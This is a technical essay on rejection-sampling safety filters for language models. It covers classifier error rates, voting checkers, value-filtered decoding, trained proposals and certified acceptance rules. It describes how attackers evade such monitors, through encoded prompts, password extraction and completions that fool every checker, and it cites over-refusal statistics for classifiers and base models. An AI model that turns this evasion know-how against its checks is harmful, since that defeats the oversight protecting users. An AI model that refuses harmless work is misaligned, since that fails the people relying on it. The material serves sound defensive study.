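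At very low error rates, the labels may be less reliable than the classifier. Redwood's labellers disagreed on 391 of the test snippets, nearly 200 times the number of the classifier's misses. A third person settled each disagreement. On the adversarial snippets, the labellers disagreed 10.2% of the time.

### Testing on the completions that the loop produces

A confidence limit applies only to the kind of text in the test. If b is at most 0.26% on the attacked prompt, the bound K(1 − s)b keeps the leak below 2.6% with ten draws. But Redwood's figure came from randomly chosen story prompts, and on deliberately altered snippets its contractors could find a miss every 26 minutes. The test set therefore has to include attacked prompts, and the operator should report b for them separately, since averaging them with thousands of easy examples could hide a high miss rate.

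The test completions should also come from the loop itself. Suppose 1% of requests are attacks, and they produce a third of the unsafe completions when a tester draws one completion per request. In a loop with K = 10, retries raise that share to 81%, so a test built from single draws gives attacks too little weight.

Redwood's researchers corrected for this by weighting. They gave each prompt a weight of 1/â, where â is its acceptance probability as estimated from 100 completions. Their estimate of the unsafe share of accepted outputs was

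F = Σ wc / Σ w

where w is the weight of an accepted snippet's prompt, and c is 1 if the snippet is injurious and 0 otherwise. An accepted snippet from a prompt on which one completion in 50 passes therefore counts 50 times.

For the final classifier, F was 2.2 in 100,000, with an interval from 0 to 5.6. Without the filter, 2.4% of completions were injurious, about a thousand times F. Bayes' rule without weights gives 2.7 in 100,000, so the weighting made little difference on these prompts. It would matter much more if the misses fell on prompts with low acceptance rates, as they do when some prompts are attacks.

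An operator with a live system can avoid the weighting by saving every completion the loop draws, including the discarded ones, and labelling a random sample. The operator can also label extra completions from the third draw onwards, where unsafe ones are more common, and count them proportionally less when computing the averages.

Measuring the false rejection rate requires its own test sets. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* measures false positives separately on short harmless prompts that tend to trigger the classifier and on long samples of random traffic. The short prompts show how often the classifier wrongly rejects outputs for people such as the nurse, and the random traffic shows how often it does so for a typical user.

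Some classifiers have a third verdict, such as "refer to a reviewer", and how it is counted can greatly change the measured error rates. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tests a detector for malicious instructions hidden in a model's input. If referrals count as detections, the detector caught 94.77% of attacks in one run, with a false-positive rate of 11.70%. If they don't, it caught 0.80%, with a false-positive rate of 1.51%. Neither pair of rates shows that the detector referred 68.5% of all traffic to a person. In a retry loop, the safe choice is to treat an uncertain verdict as a rejection, and the operator should then count it the same way when measuring b and r.

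### Error rates of current classifiers

General-purpose safety classifiers still make far more errors than Redwood's did on its narrow task. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on 5,000 sets, each containing a prompt, a language model's reasoning and its final response. The sets came from four models, two of which had been edited to suppress refusals, and 45% of the final responses were unsafe.

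YuFeng-XGuard-8B, a classifier from Alibaba, had the best balance of errors on final responses. It missed 10.60% of the unsafe ones and rejected 14.76% of the safe ones. With those rates and K = 10, an unsafe response would get through 65% of the time for the attacked prompt and about once in 400 requests for the ordinary prompt. With a single draw, one would get through about 10% of the time for the attacked prompt.

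Of the other classifiers, Google's ShieldGemma models and LlamaGuard-2 rejected safe text much more often than they missed unsafe text, while LlamaGuard-4, WildGuard and OpenAI's GPTSafeGuard did the opposite. Some of these differences reflect the default thresholds. An operator who can read the underlying score can change the threshold, which moves the classifier along its ROC curve.

Attackers can raise the error rates further by encoding the prompt, for example in Base64 or with a cipher that shifts each letter. Wu and colleagues report these results as F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged responses that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe responses that are flagged). On final responses, YuFeng-XGuard-8B scored 86.11% overall but 35.16% when the prompts were encoded, and no classifier scored above 43% on encoded prompts. The two ShieldGemma models had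 identical scores on every part of the encoded set, probably because both flagged nearly everything. F1 also falls when fewer responses are unsafe, so part of the drop may come from language models that failed to decode the request.

Three language models supplied the labels by majority vote. People re-labelled a case only when none of the models in the majority could quote supporting text, so the measured error rates include some mistakes by the labelling models. The miss rate of YuFeng-XGuard-8B is still within the 2% to 50% range that Eiras and colleagues found for other judges.

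The safe responses in this test also differ from everyday traffic. More than half of the prompts were harmful, so many of the safe responses were refusals or cautious answers to dangerous requests, and a classifier can easily mistake these for harmful responses. This partly explains why the false rejection rates are so much higher than the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's narrower filter.

A classifier's error rate can also vary by language. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) ran several classifiers on 669,280 requests to write misinformation, all of which the researchers considered unsafe. One classifier flagged fewer than 10% of the requests in Igbo, while the rate in other languages often exceeded 30 to 50%. These figures are not estimates of b, because the classifiers were judging prompts rather than outputs, but an operator who serves many languages should measure b in each one.

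### What a strict filter removes besides harm

A filter can have a low refusal rate and still change what users receive. DeepMind's 2021 study, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, examined this with a 1.4-billion-parameter language model and a separate toxicity classifier. The system drew up to four continuations and returned the first with a toxicity score below 0.01. If none scored that low, it returned the one with the lowest score, even though that continuation had failed the check.

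The researchers scored the results with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier built for online comments, and had not used it for the filtering. They drew 25 continuations for each prompt and recorded whether at least one scored above 0.5.

| Kind of prompt | Unfiltered | Filtered, up to four draws |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 87% | 31% |
| Non-toxic | 44% | 5% |
| No prompt | 16% | 1% |

Human raters confirmed that toxicity had fallen on average. But with the strongest combinations of filtering methods, they judged that most of the continuations Perspective still scored above 0.75 were not toxic. One of these, a description of a Belgian-style ale, scored 0.90.

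By Bayes' rule, when filtering removes most of the toxic text, a larger share of an automatic judge's remaining flags are likely to be mistakes. Suppose the judge detects 90% of toxic text and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If 10% of the text is toxic, 9% of the flags are mistakes. If filtering reduces the toxic share to 0.5%, 69% of the flags are mistakes, although the judge has not changed. An operator who then tightens the filter further to improve the judge's score is mainly removing harmless text.

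Much of that text concerned particular groups. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the unfiltered model's continuations but in 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5. For a model trained only on the least toxic documents, the share among flagged continuations was 30.2%. One of the researchers read 50 of these and judged about a third toxic, a third harmless and a third unclear.

Dialect had a similar effect. Perspective scored 27.9% of tweets in African-American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of tweets in white-aligned English. Models trained on filtered text became worse at predicting both kinds, and the decline was larger for African-American English. It was also larger for text about actresses than about actors, and for text about Hispanic Americans than about European Americans. These declines came from filtering the training data, but a retry loop uses the same kind of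 classifier and can inherit the same bias.

Retrying makes this bias harder to notice. If safe answers to a prompt fall into two groups, X and Y, the loop changes the odds between them as follows:

odds of X to Y after filtering = odds before × (1 − r_X) / (1 − r_Y)

Suppose half of the safe answers mention a same-sex couple, and a strict classifier rejects 90% of those and 50% of the others. Only one in six delivered answers will then mention a same-sex couple. With K = 10, fewer than 3% of these requests reach the fallback, so an operator is unlikely to notice the problem from the refusal rate. To detect it, the operator has to compare the accepted answers with the base model's unfiltered ones.

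Loss per token, the usual measure of a language model's quality, can also fail to reveal the problem. It is the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens of a text, so it rises when a model becomes less likely to write that text. If a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the DeepMind researchers' limit on this rise is −(ln ε)/n for a text of n tokens. Filtering multiplies the probability of a text y by c(y)/a, where c(y) is the chance that the filter accepts y and a is the chance that it accepts a random output of the model. Since a is at most 1, this factor is at least ε, which gives the limit.

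If every text has at least an ε = 10⁻⁸ chance of passing, filtering can raise the loss on a 200-token text by at most 0.09 per token. That is small compared with the unfiltered model's loss of about 3.4 on sentences about actors, so a filter could reject all but one in 100 million texts that mention actresses and still look almost harmless by this measure. Because the bound depends on the minimum chance for any single text, a high overall acceptance rate does not ensure a small loss on every text. If the loop has no such minimum, a text that the classifier always rejects has zero probability and infinite loss.

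### Over-refusal in newer systems

Recent classifiers still reject harmless text because of its subject. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, GPTSafeGuard flagged a general overview of investment products as unqualified financial advice. Benchmarks can show such patterns but provide little information about how many users encounter them. Cunningham and colleagues measured this directly for their system, using refusals on live traffic during the first week after deployment.

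The base model itself can also refuse too much. *BioFirewall* gave three Claude models harmless and toxin-related biological sequences to screen. Claude Sonnet 5 declined 37.6% of the harmless sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 declined 6.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none. Sonnet and Opus also declined 82.8% and 76.4% of the toxins, so their refusals depended to some extent on the hazard, much more so for Opus than for Sonnet.

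The classifier normally accepts refusals like these and the loop stops, so a strict threshold does not cause them and loosening it does not prevent them. Measuring only r and the fallback rate would miss them, so an operator should also count how many accepted completions are refusals of harmless requests.

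## Repeated votes, checks during generation and better proposals

Besides setting the draw limit and the threshold, an operator can change the sampling loop itself. Having several checkers vote on each completion reduces checking errors, checking during generation shortens failed attempts, and drawing from a better proposal makes safe completions more common. All three help when the base model is already safe fairly often, but the attacked prompt is much harder for all of them.

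### Several checkers vote on each completion

In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, a workshop paper published in September 2026, Watts and Sokol replace the single check with a vote among language models. These models have identical instructions but run at a temperature above zero, so they can disagree about the same text.

1. The base model writes a completion.
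2. Each of n checkers judges it independently and votes to approve or reject it.
3. If at least k checkers approve, the system delivers the completion. Otherwise it discards the completion and returns to step 1, with no draw limit.

Let v_safe be the chance that one checker approves a safe completion. If the votes are independent, a safe completion passes with probability

1 − r = Σ C(n, i) v_safeⁱ (1 − v_safe)^(n−i), summing over i from k to n

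The same sum with v_unsafe, the chance that one checker approves an unsafe completion, gives the false pass rate b. The failure rate is the unsafe share of accepted outputs, (1 − s)b / a, as for any other check. If one check takes c_r times as much compute as one generation, each delivered output takes as much compute as (1 + n c_r) / a generations on average.

Watts and Sokol tested the method on two tasks. In the first, GPT-4o-mini had to find the positive p for which the roots of x² + px + 12 = 0 differ by 1. The answer is 7, but Watts and Sokol then sent a scripted reply insisting that it was 5, and the model ended with a wrong answer in 62 of 100 trials. The checkers received only the problem and the final answer. In the second task, a customer-service bot built on GPT-3.5 Turbo had to keep a password secret. It revealed something about the password in 11 of 50 trials with one attack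 prompt. The checkers received both the attack and the reply.

Each experiment used six checkers and ran until the system had accepted 1,000 responses. The paper gives the threshold as four approvals.

| | Mathematics | Password |
|---|---|---|
| Failures without checkers, in the earlier trials | 62% | 22% |
| Responses drawn to get 1,000 accepted | 2,405 | 1,137 |
| Failures among accepted responses | 15.6% | 3.2% |
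| 95% interval for that rate | 13.4 to 17.8% | 2.3 to 4.5% |
| Forecast from average approval rates | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Forecast from each completion's own approval rate | 17.2% | 4.2% |

The runs probably required three approvals, not four. With the approval rates that Watts and Sokol measured, the formulas predict failure rates of 3.7% and 0.35% if four approvals are required. They match the published forecasts only if three are required. The discrepancy probably arose because the definition of k changed. In the preprint of the same title, Watts and Sokol (2024) use k for the number of disapprovals that triggers a new draw. With six checkers, four disapprovals leave at most two approvals, so a completion needs three approvals to pass.

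The improvement on the password task is also smaller than it appears in the table. Of 1,137 responses drawn, the system rejected 137, only one of them wrongly, and accepted 32 unsafe ones. So 168 responses (14.8%) were unsafe, compared with 22% in the earlier trials. The six checkers let through 19% of these unsafe responses, more than the 8% expected from the average approval rates.

### Why some unsafe completions keep winning the vote

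The first forecast treats all unsafe completions as equally likely to win approval. The second uses a sample of completions, each judged 50 times, and gives every completion j its own chance p_j of passing the vote:

failure rate = (sum of p_j over unsafe completions) / (sum of p_j over all completions)

This forecast is less optimistic because the vote favors the unsafe completions that checkers are most likely to approve. Suppose that checkers approve unsafe completions 20% of the time on average. Every unsafe completion could have a 20% approval rate, or a quarter of them could have a rate of 80% and the rest a rate of zero.

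| | Every unsafe completion at 20% | A quarter at 80%, the rest at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| b with 6 checkers, 3 approvals | 9.9% | 24.6% |
| b with 60 checkers, 30 approvals | About 2 in 10 million | 25% |

More votes average out the checkers' random errors, but they also make a completion that misleads most checkers slightly more likely to pass. An operator who measures only the average approval rate cannot tell the two columns apart.

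### When failures fall exponentially

Watts and Sokol argue that the failure rate can fall exponentially as the system does more checking. Suppose the operator uses n checkers and requires a fixed share β of their votes. As n grows, a completion with an approval rate above β becomes almost certain to pass. One with an approval rate v below β passes with a probability that shrinks roughly as e^(−nD), where D is the KL divergence between a vote that approves with probability β and one that approves with probability v. The amount of checking grows only in proportion to n.

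The argument holds only if the output with the highest approval rate is safe. In that case, the operator can set β above the approval rate of every unsafe output and still let some safe ones through. If the output with the highest approval rate is unsafe, any β high enough to exclude it also excludes every safe output, and a stricter vote makes the system more likely to deliver that unsafe output.

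The condition held among the completions that Watts and Sokol sampled. Under their more cautious forecast, each tenfold reduction in failures requires about 10 more generations per output on the mathematics task and 13 more on the password task. If that trend continued, a failure rate of one in a trillion would require 109 times as many generations as an unchecked answer on the mathematics task and 160 times as many on the password task.

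Samples of 62 wrong answers and 11 unsafe replies are too small to support such a forecast. Suppose that 1% of the wrong answers in the mathematics task passed every vote. The failure rate could then never fall below 1.6%, however many checkers voted, yet more than half of all samples of 62 wrong answers would contain no such answer. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee the condition when the number of possible responses is enormous. The condition is most plausible in the mathematics task, where the checkers saw only a final answer and few different answers were likely.

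The compute formula in their proof also omits how often the base model writes each output. If S is the chance that a draw is safe and has an approval rate above β, a system that takes many votes per draw needs about 1/S draws for each output it delivers, and every draw needs its own set of votes. On the attacked prompt S is at most 0.01, so the system needs at least 100 draws. The failure rate can still fall exponentially as compute increases, but the system needs much more compute to begin with.

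### Voting on the attacked prompt

The password prompt was an attack, but the base model kept the secret about 80% of the time. If it had kept the secret only 1% of the time, and the six checkers had made the same errors as in the experiment, about 95% of accepted replies would have been unsafe.

A better check can compensate for a low s if its remaining errors are random. Suppose three checkers each have the error rates of the running examples, two must approve, and K = 10. Suppose also that their false rejections are random, so voting reduces r from 5% to 0.7%. The leak on the attacked prompt, which is 9.1% with a single check, then depends on what causes the 1% false pass rate.

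| Source of each checker's false passes | Leak with three checkers |
|---|---|
| Random errors, equally likely on every unsafe completion | 0.28% |
| Half random errors, half completions that mislead every checker | 4.7% |
| Only completions that mislead every checker | 9.1% |

An attacker has a strong incentive to look for prompts in the bottom row. An operator can estimate which row applies by running the checkers many times on the same unsafe completions, as Watts and Sokol did, and looking for completions that most checkers approve. Repeated votes don't help if a classifier always gives the same verdict on the same text, so the operator would need different models or different instructions.

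Voting can use more compute than generation. In the password task, one check took 1.41 times as much compute as one reply, so an accepted reply took nearly eleven times as much as an unchecked one. Watts and Sokol suggest using smaller models as checkers, or running the checkers one at a time and stopping once the result is settled. On the attacked prompt, the first two of three checkers would reject nearly every completion, so the third would rarely have to run.

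### Predicting a safe ending

However accurate the vote, the system still generates a whole completion before it rejects it. Value-filtered decoding, the token-by-token method that Einbinder and colleagues published in May 2026, rejects text as soon as a harmful ending becomes likely. It relies on a value function:

V_t = the chance that the finished response will be safe, given the prompt and the first t tokens, if the base model continues normally

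Before the first token, V₀ equals s. After the last token, the response is either safe or unsafe, so V_t is 1 or 0. In between, V_t is the average of its possible values after the next token, weighted by the probability of each token.

The system accepts a candidate token only if the value after adding it is at least a threshold τ. If Z is the total probability of the acceptable tokens, the filtered model picks the next token with probability

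q(token) = p(token) / Z if V_t ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

This method stays as close as possible to the base model's choice of next token but, like word-by-word blocking, does not reproduce the distribution of whole responses conditioned on safety.

If the values were exact, filtering would produce only safe responses, because the value at the last token is 0 or 1 and the rule accepts only 1. An accepted text would also always have an acceptable continuation, because V_t is an average and at least one next token must have a value as high as the current one. The system might still fail to draw that token, since it tries only a limited number of candidates (40 in the main experiments). If none passes, it uses the candidate with the highest estimated value instead of refusing. Unsafe responses therefore come from errors in the estimates or from this fallback.

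### What early rejection saves

Suppose that every response to a prompt has 160 tokens and that the first token determines whether the response is harmful. The model draws a first token that leads to a safe response only 1% of the time. With a perfect check on whole completions, getting a safe response takes 100 draws on average, or 16,000 tokens. With a perfect check on each token, it still takes an average of 100 attempts at the first token, but the other 159 tokens pass on the first try, for an average total of 259 tokens. The expected number of attempts is still 1/s, but each failed attempt uses one token instead of 160.

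The saving depends on how early the predictor detects the problem. If it cannot detect the harmful opening until token 80, a system that then restarts from the prompt uses about 8,100 tokens. Value-filtered decoding cannot restart, because it never removes an accepted token. It continues from the harmful opening and chooses the least bad candidate at every step.

An error at the first token has the same effect. If the predictor gives the harmful opening a value of 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the system accepts it on the first attempt 99% of the time. If the predictor instead gives the safe opening 0.4 and the harmful one 0.1, the system rejects both and uses its fallback. The fallback picks the safe opening whenever it is among the 40 candidates, which happens in a third of requests.

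A wrong rejection can also make a safe response unsafe, because the replacement token changes what follows. Einbinder and colleagues show this in three of six examples, which they chose to illustrate both successes and failures. In one, the base model declined to discuss making a Molotov cocktail and suggested reading about the history of the term. The filter replaced a word partway through the refusal, and the new continuation began to describe the device's components.

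The researchers' predictor is a small network that takes the base model's internal activations as input. They trained it on 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 responses each, labelled by a language-model judge. At a cut-off of 0.5, it identified 53% to 78% of the unsafe responses, depending on the prompt set and which quarter of the response it scored. Its predicted probabilities were off by 13 to 20 percentage points on average.

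### A limit on disturbed safe responses

Checking every token gives a safe response many chances to fail. If the predictor independently rejected 1% of the tokens in safe responses, it would disturb 80% of all safe responses of 160 tokens. Einbinder and colleagues prove a limit on this error for exact values. For a single prompt, it is

P(V_t falls below τ at some point | the response is safe) ≤ [τ / (1 − τ)] × [(1 − s) / s]

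The proof tracks the odds of an unsafe ending, (1 − V_t) / V_t, over only the responses that turn out to be safe. There, the odds behave like a player's money in a fair game, so their average stays at the starting value, (1 − s) / s. The chance that they ever reach a given level is at most the starting value divided by that level. V_t is below τ exactly when the odds are above (1 − τ) / τ, and using that level in the bound gives the formula.

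With τ = 0.5, the filter disturbs at most 2% of safe responses to the ordinary prompt. For the attacked prompt, the formula gives a bound of 99, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound is informative only if τ is below s, and a threshold that low filters out very little.

The proof fails when a network estimates the values, so the researchers calibrate the threshold on data. They collect responses known to be safe, record the lowest estimated value in each, and choose the highest threshold that would have disturbed no more than a target share of them. With 860 safe responses and a target of 5%, at most 42 may fall below the threshold. This guarantee holds for any predictor, because a poor one leads to a low threshold. But it holds only on average, and only for traffic that resembles the calibration data. The guarantee limits how often the filter disturbs safe responses,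 but not how many unsafe ones get through.

### What the filter achieved in tests

On HH-RLHF, a public collection of prompts, 84% of the unfiltered responses were harmless. The table shows the results for different target shares of disturbed safe responses, using 40 candidates per token.

| Target share disturbed | Harmless | Helpful | Responses left unchanged | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
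| 5% | 83% | 50% | 83% | 69 |
| 25% | 90% | 48% | 64% | 65 |
| 45% | 94% | 45% | 44% | 62 |
| 85% | 96% | 42% | 13% | 45 |

At the 5% target, the filter made no measurable difference to safety. At the 45% target, it removed more than half of the harmful responses, but it changed 56% of all responses although only 16% had been harmful. Some of the fall in helpfulness is desirable, because the judge counted compliance with a harmful request as helpful.

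The rule depends only on which side of the threshold an estimate falls, so small errors matter mainly near the threshold. Einbinder and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the estimates. When the noise had twice the spread of the estimates, harmlessness stayed at about 94% on HH-RLHF but fell from 93.5% to 87.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, another set of prompts. The filter did better than controlled decoding, an existing method that favours high-value tokens without excluding any, in 14 of 15 comparisons. However, errors caused by an attacker would not be random, and the tests did not include prompts written to defeat safety training.

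### Filtering tokens on the attacked prompt

V₀ is the average of the values after the first token, so a sampled first token has at most an s/τ chance of leading to a value of τ or higher. For the attacked prompt and a threshold of 0.5, this chance is at most 2%. Forty candidates therefore include an acceptable one at most 55% of the time, and the other requests go to the fallback at the first token.

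Even so, 55% would be a large improvement. With exact values, the system could respond safely to about half of these requests while processing only about 200 tokens for a 160-token response. Sampling up to 10 whole completions (K = 10) would find a safe one less than 10% of the time and generate up to 1,600 tokens.

With realistic errors the result is much worse. If the predictor is as accurate on first tokens as in the running examples, it accepts 1% of the harmful openings and rejects 5% of the safe ones. Then 27% of requests start with a safe opening, 28% start with a harmful one that passed by mistake, and the remaining 46% go to the fallback, where nearly all the candidates are harmful. Later checks may still redirect some of these responses, but the model is unlikely to refuse once it has begun to comply.

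An operator can limit the damage by returning a fixed refusal when every candidate token fails, and by running the ordinary safety classifier on the finished response. The token filter then only has to improve the completions that reach the final check, rather than guarantee safety by itself.

### Training a better proposal

Kim and colleagues' method, GUARD, trains a second model to improve the completions. The target distribution q is the base model's distribution p conditioned on acceptance, which is what a sampling loop with no limit on attempts produces.

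Kim and colleagues prove that training alone cannot always reach q. Suppose a model writes a logic problem followed by a proposed solution, and the check accepts the text only if the solution is correct. A token-by-token model that matched q would then give every solvable problem a positive probability and every unsolvable one a probability of zero. Computing the model's probability of writing a given problem takes little time, so this would be a quick way to find out whether the problem has a solution. Most computer scientists believe that no method can do this quickly for all such problems.

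GUARD therefore trains a model p′ to approximate q and keeps the check:

1. Instruct the base model to satisfy the condition, and use it with that instruction as the first proposal.
2. Draw completions from the proposal and apply the check.
3. Update the proposal to reduce its divergence from q, so that it becomes more likely to write accepted texts in the proportions that q requires.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. As the proposal improves, more of its completions pass, so each round provides more training data.
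5. In live use, draw from the trained proposal until a completion passes the check.

The last step keeps the condition strict however imperfect the training was. The outputs follow a distribution q′, which is p′ conditioned on acceptance. If a′ is the chance that a draw from p′ passes, then q′(y) = p′(y) / a′ on every accepted text. Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

D(q‖p′) = D(q‖q′) − ln a′

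The first term on the right measures how far the outputs are from the ideal distribution, and the second grows with the number of draws. Neither can be negative, so training that makes the left side small also makes both terms small.

### How much the acceptance rate rose

In the first experiment, Gemma 2B had to write a text of 30 tokens containing the word "amazing". The trained proposal succeeded in 41.6% of draws, or about once in 2.4, compared with 0.23%, or once in 435, for the base model. In the second, a version of GPT-2 had to write a very positive last sentence for a story with a sad opening. Acceptance rose from 0.5% to 30.6%, so the average number of draws needed fell from 200 to 3.3.

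Training used 800,000 draws in the first experiment and saved about 433 draws per accepted text. The savings therefore offset the training draws after about 1,850 accepted texts, not counting the compute for the training updates.

Instructing the model to meet the condition, without training it, also raised the acceptance rate but made the outputs less varied. The word "amazing" appeared mostly near the beginning of the text, whereas under q it appeared throughout. The instructed model's stories also turned cheerful too soon. Adding a safety instruction to get more completions accepted may likewise make the answers more alike.

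*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* improves the proposal during use, without training. After each draw, it records every opening that can no longer lead to a valid text and excludes those openings from later draws. In an example with a simple grammar for sums, one invalid draw removes 63% of the base model's probability, compared with 9% if only the opening that failed is excluded. On some tasks that generate software test files, the method reduced the rejection rate to between 70% and 95% after 100 draws, while excluding only failed openings left it above 99% after 1,000.

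A safety classifier usually cannot reject a response from its opening alone, as a grammar can, because a response that starts badly may still end in a refusal. The recorded openings apply only to the prompt that produced them, so the method is most useful for drawing many outputs from the same prompt.

### Better proposals on the attacked prompt

A better proposal improves safety as well as speed if it raises s without changing the classifier's error rates. The table starts from the attacked prompt and keeps r = 0.05 and b = 0.01.

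| s under the proposal | Expected draws, no limit | Unsafe share of accepted outputs | Leak, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 51.5 | 51% | 9.1% |
| 0.1 | 9.6 | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| 0.3 | 3.4 | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.12% | 0.12% |

GUARD would not produce this improvement if the operator trained the proposal against the same classifier that checks its outputs. The target q includes the unsafe completions that the classifier accepts by mistake. On the attacked prompt they make up 51% of q, so a proposal that matched q exactly would pass the check on every draw and deliver an unsafe completion 51% of the time. With the base model as the proposal, ten draws deliver one only 9.1% of the time, because most requests end in the fallback refusal. Training would remove the failed draws that lead to that refusal. The false pass rate b on the new model's unsafe completions would rise from 1% to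 100%.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GUARD can produce undesirable text when the filter misjudges it. An operator can reduce this problem by training the proposal with human labels or a different classifier instead of the deployed one. The operator should then measure b again on the new proposal's completions, since two classifiers may share some errors.

An attacker chooses the wording of a prompt after training has finished, so the prompt may also be unlike anything the proposal was trained on. If that wording defeats the proposal too, s stays close to 0.01, and the loop needs as many draws as before. Kim and colleagues suggest using GUARD against attempts to defeat safety training, but they tested it only on the word and story tasks.

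## Acceptance rules whose bound holds for every prompt

The bound K(1 − s)b limits the leak from a classifier loop, but nobody can measure b on an unseen attack. Some acceptance rules use no classifier and instead compare a completion's probability under two or more language models, rejecting it if one model makes it far more probable than the others do. Their bounds hold for every prompt, including attacks invented after deployment, but depend on assumptions about the models.

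### Origins in copyright protection

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, wanted to limit the chance that a model reproduces a copyrighted work from its training data. For each work C, they compare the model p with a "safe" model trained without access to C. They call p "k-near access-free" if, for every prompt x, work C and output y,

p(y|x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y|x)

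Here k is the permitted gap in bits. Adding up both sides over all the outputs that closely resemble C gives

P(p copies C | x) ≤ 2^k × P(safe_C copies C | x)

A model trained without a certain poem could normally reproduce it only by coincidence. If the chance of that is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and k is 20, the protected model copies the poem with probability at most 2⁻⁸⁰, or about one in 10²⁴.

Vyas and colleagues avoid training a safe model for every work by splitting the training data in two, with each work in only one part, and training a model on each part. For any given work, one of the two models was trained without it. The final system favours outputs that are probable under both models. In a demonstration with small pictures, the researchers added many copies of two images to the data. A model trained on all the data reproduced both images, but one partial model reproduced only the first and the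 other only the second, so neither image was probable under both partial models.

The guarantee is relative to the safe model, so it permits any copying that the safe model would also do. If a user writes "print the following text" and pastes in a protected poem, the safe model copies the poem too, and the bound allows it. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable, since people don't blame a word processor for what its user pastes into it. An operator worried about harm can't reason this way, because dangerous instructions are just as dangerous when the safe model would also have written them.

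*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can meet the definition and still enable verbatim copying. The definition's guarantee covers a single prompt that is independent of the training data, but not a series of prompts. Suppose the limit k is 20 bits and the safe model gives each next word of a poem a 1 in 32 chance. A model that always supplies the right word differs from the safe model by only 5 bits on each request, so a user can get the whole poem by asking for one word at a time.

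### VALID: comparing a general model with a narrow one

VALID, the method in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, adapts this idea to keep a chatbot on its subject. It uses a general model L and a much smaller guide model G, trained only on permitted text. For a prompt x:

1. Draw a completion y, of n tokens, from L.
2. Compute L(y|x), the probability of y under the general model given the prompt, and G(y), its probability under the guide without the prompt.
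3. Deliver y if log₂[L(y|x) / G(y)] ≤ kn.
4. Otherwise discard y and draw again. After T failed draws, abstain.

T is the maximum number of draws, and k is now the permitted gap in bits per token. The gap is limited per token because the total gap between L and G grows with length. If L gives each token of a permitted text a probability of 0.1 and G gives it 0.05, the ratio between their probabilities for the whole text doubles with every token, so a fixed limit on that ratio would reject all long answers, even harmless ones.

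The bound takes only a few steps to derive. A draw can deliver y only if y passes the test, and then L(y|x) is at most 2^(kn)G(y). L(y|x) is also the chance of drawing y, so no single draw delivers y with a greater probability than 2^(kn)G(y). The loop makes at most T draws, and adding their chances gives

P(deliver y | x) ≤ 2^(kn) · T · G(y)

The prompt x does not appear on the right-hand side because the guide never receives it. The chance of getting this particular output therefore stays below the same number whatever an attacker writes.

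If the guide assigns a forbidden text of 20 tokens an average probability of 2⁻¹⁰ per token, about one in a thousand, then with k = 5 and one draw the bound is 2¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻²⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. For a permitted text of the same length with an average of 2⁻⁴ per token, the bound is 2²⁰, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1.

A better attack normally makes the harmful text more probable under L. Under VALID, that also widens the gap between L and G until the text fails the test. The paper's example is the sentence "The cow drinks milk". A prompt that orders the model to repeat the sentence makes it so probable that it is rejected. The sentence may pass after a vague question about animals, but the model then seldom writes it. The attacker's best prompt therefore raises the probability of the text to just below the limit.

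### How tight the bounds were

The researchers tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. The general model was a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters for the plays and the news, and Llama-3-8B for the medical questions. The guides had between 34 and 184 million parameters. When k was set so that the test wrongly rejected 10% of permitted texts, the bound was below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95% of the forbidden samples in all three subjects.

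On the medical questions, setting k = 5.35 rejected 99% of the forbidden samples and only 1% of the permitted ones. Tighter bounds required a smaller k, which caused more false rejections. Getting every forbidden sample below 10⁻⁵ with a single draw required a false rejection rate of 15%.

They also measured the effect on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions. An item counted as correct only if Llama chose the right short answer and the ratio test accepted the benchmark's own written answer.

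| Largest bound on any forbidden sample | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

On medical questions from MMLU, a broader exam-style benchmark, the score was 37.1% at the loosest certified setting and 14.1% at 10⁻¹⁰. The guide was trained on PubMedQA's training questions, which may explain why it performed worse on other medical text.

Raising T, the maximum number of draws, from one to five roughly halved the false rejection rate for permitted requests at most settings. It loosens each bound by at most a factor of five, which hardly matters when the bound is 10⁻¹⁰. Since four extra draws only halved the rate, the rejections must be concentrated on certain prompts.

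### A bound on each output, not on all of them

VALID limits the chance of each forbidden output separately, but the operator cares about the chance of getting any of them. The same advice can be worded in an enormous number of ways. For example, a 20-token text with four acceptable choices at each position has 4²⁰ versions, about a trillion. If the bound on each version is 10⁻¹⁰, the bounds add up to about 110, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1.

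For forbidden texts of length n, the sum of the bounds is 2^(kn) · T times the guide's total chance of writing any of them. With k = 5.35 and n = 100, the first factor is about 10¹⁶¹. The guide's chance of writing something forbidden would have to be smaller than 10⁻¹⁶¹ for the total to be informative, and no amount of sampling could establish that. The researchers acknowledge that the total is intractable and that nobody can describe the forbidden set precisely, so they report the largest bound over a sample of forbidden texts instead.

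That substitute is easy to misread. The paper gives the example of a service that receives 10 requests per second and whose operator can tolerate one output from such a sample per year. It recommends a bound of about 10⁻⁹ on each text. The service handles about 315 million requests a year, so that bound is low enough if the sample is a single text. For a sample of 1,000 texts, the combined bound is 1,000 times as high and would allow one such output roughly every day.

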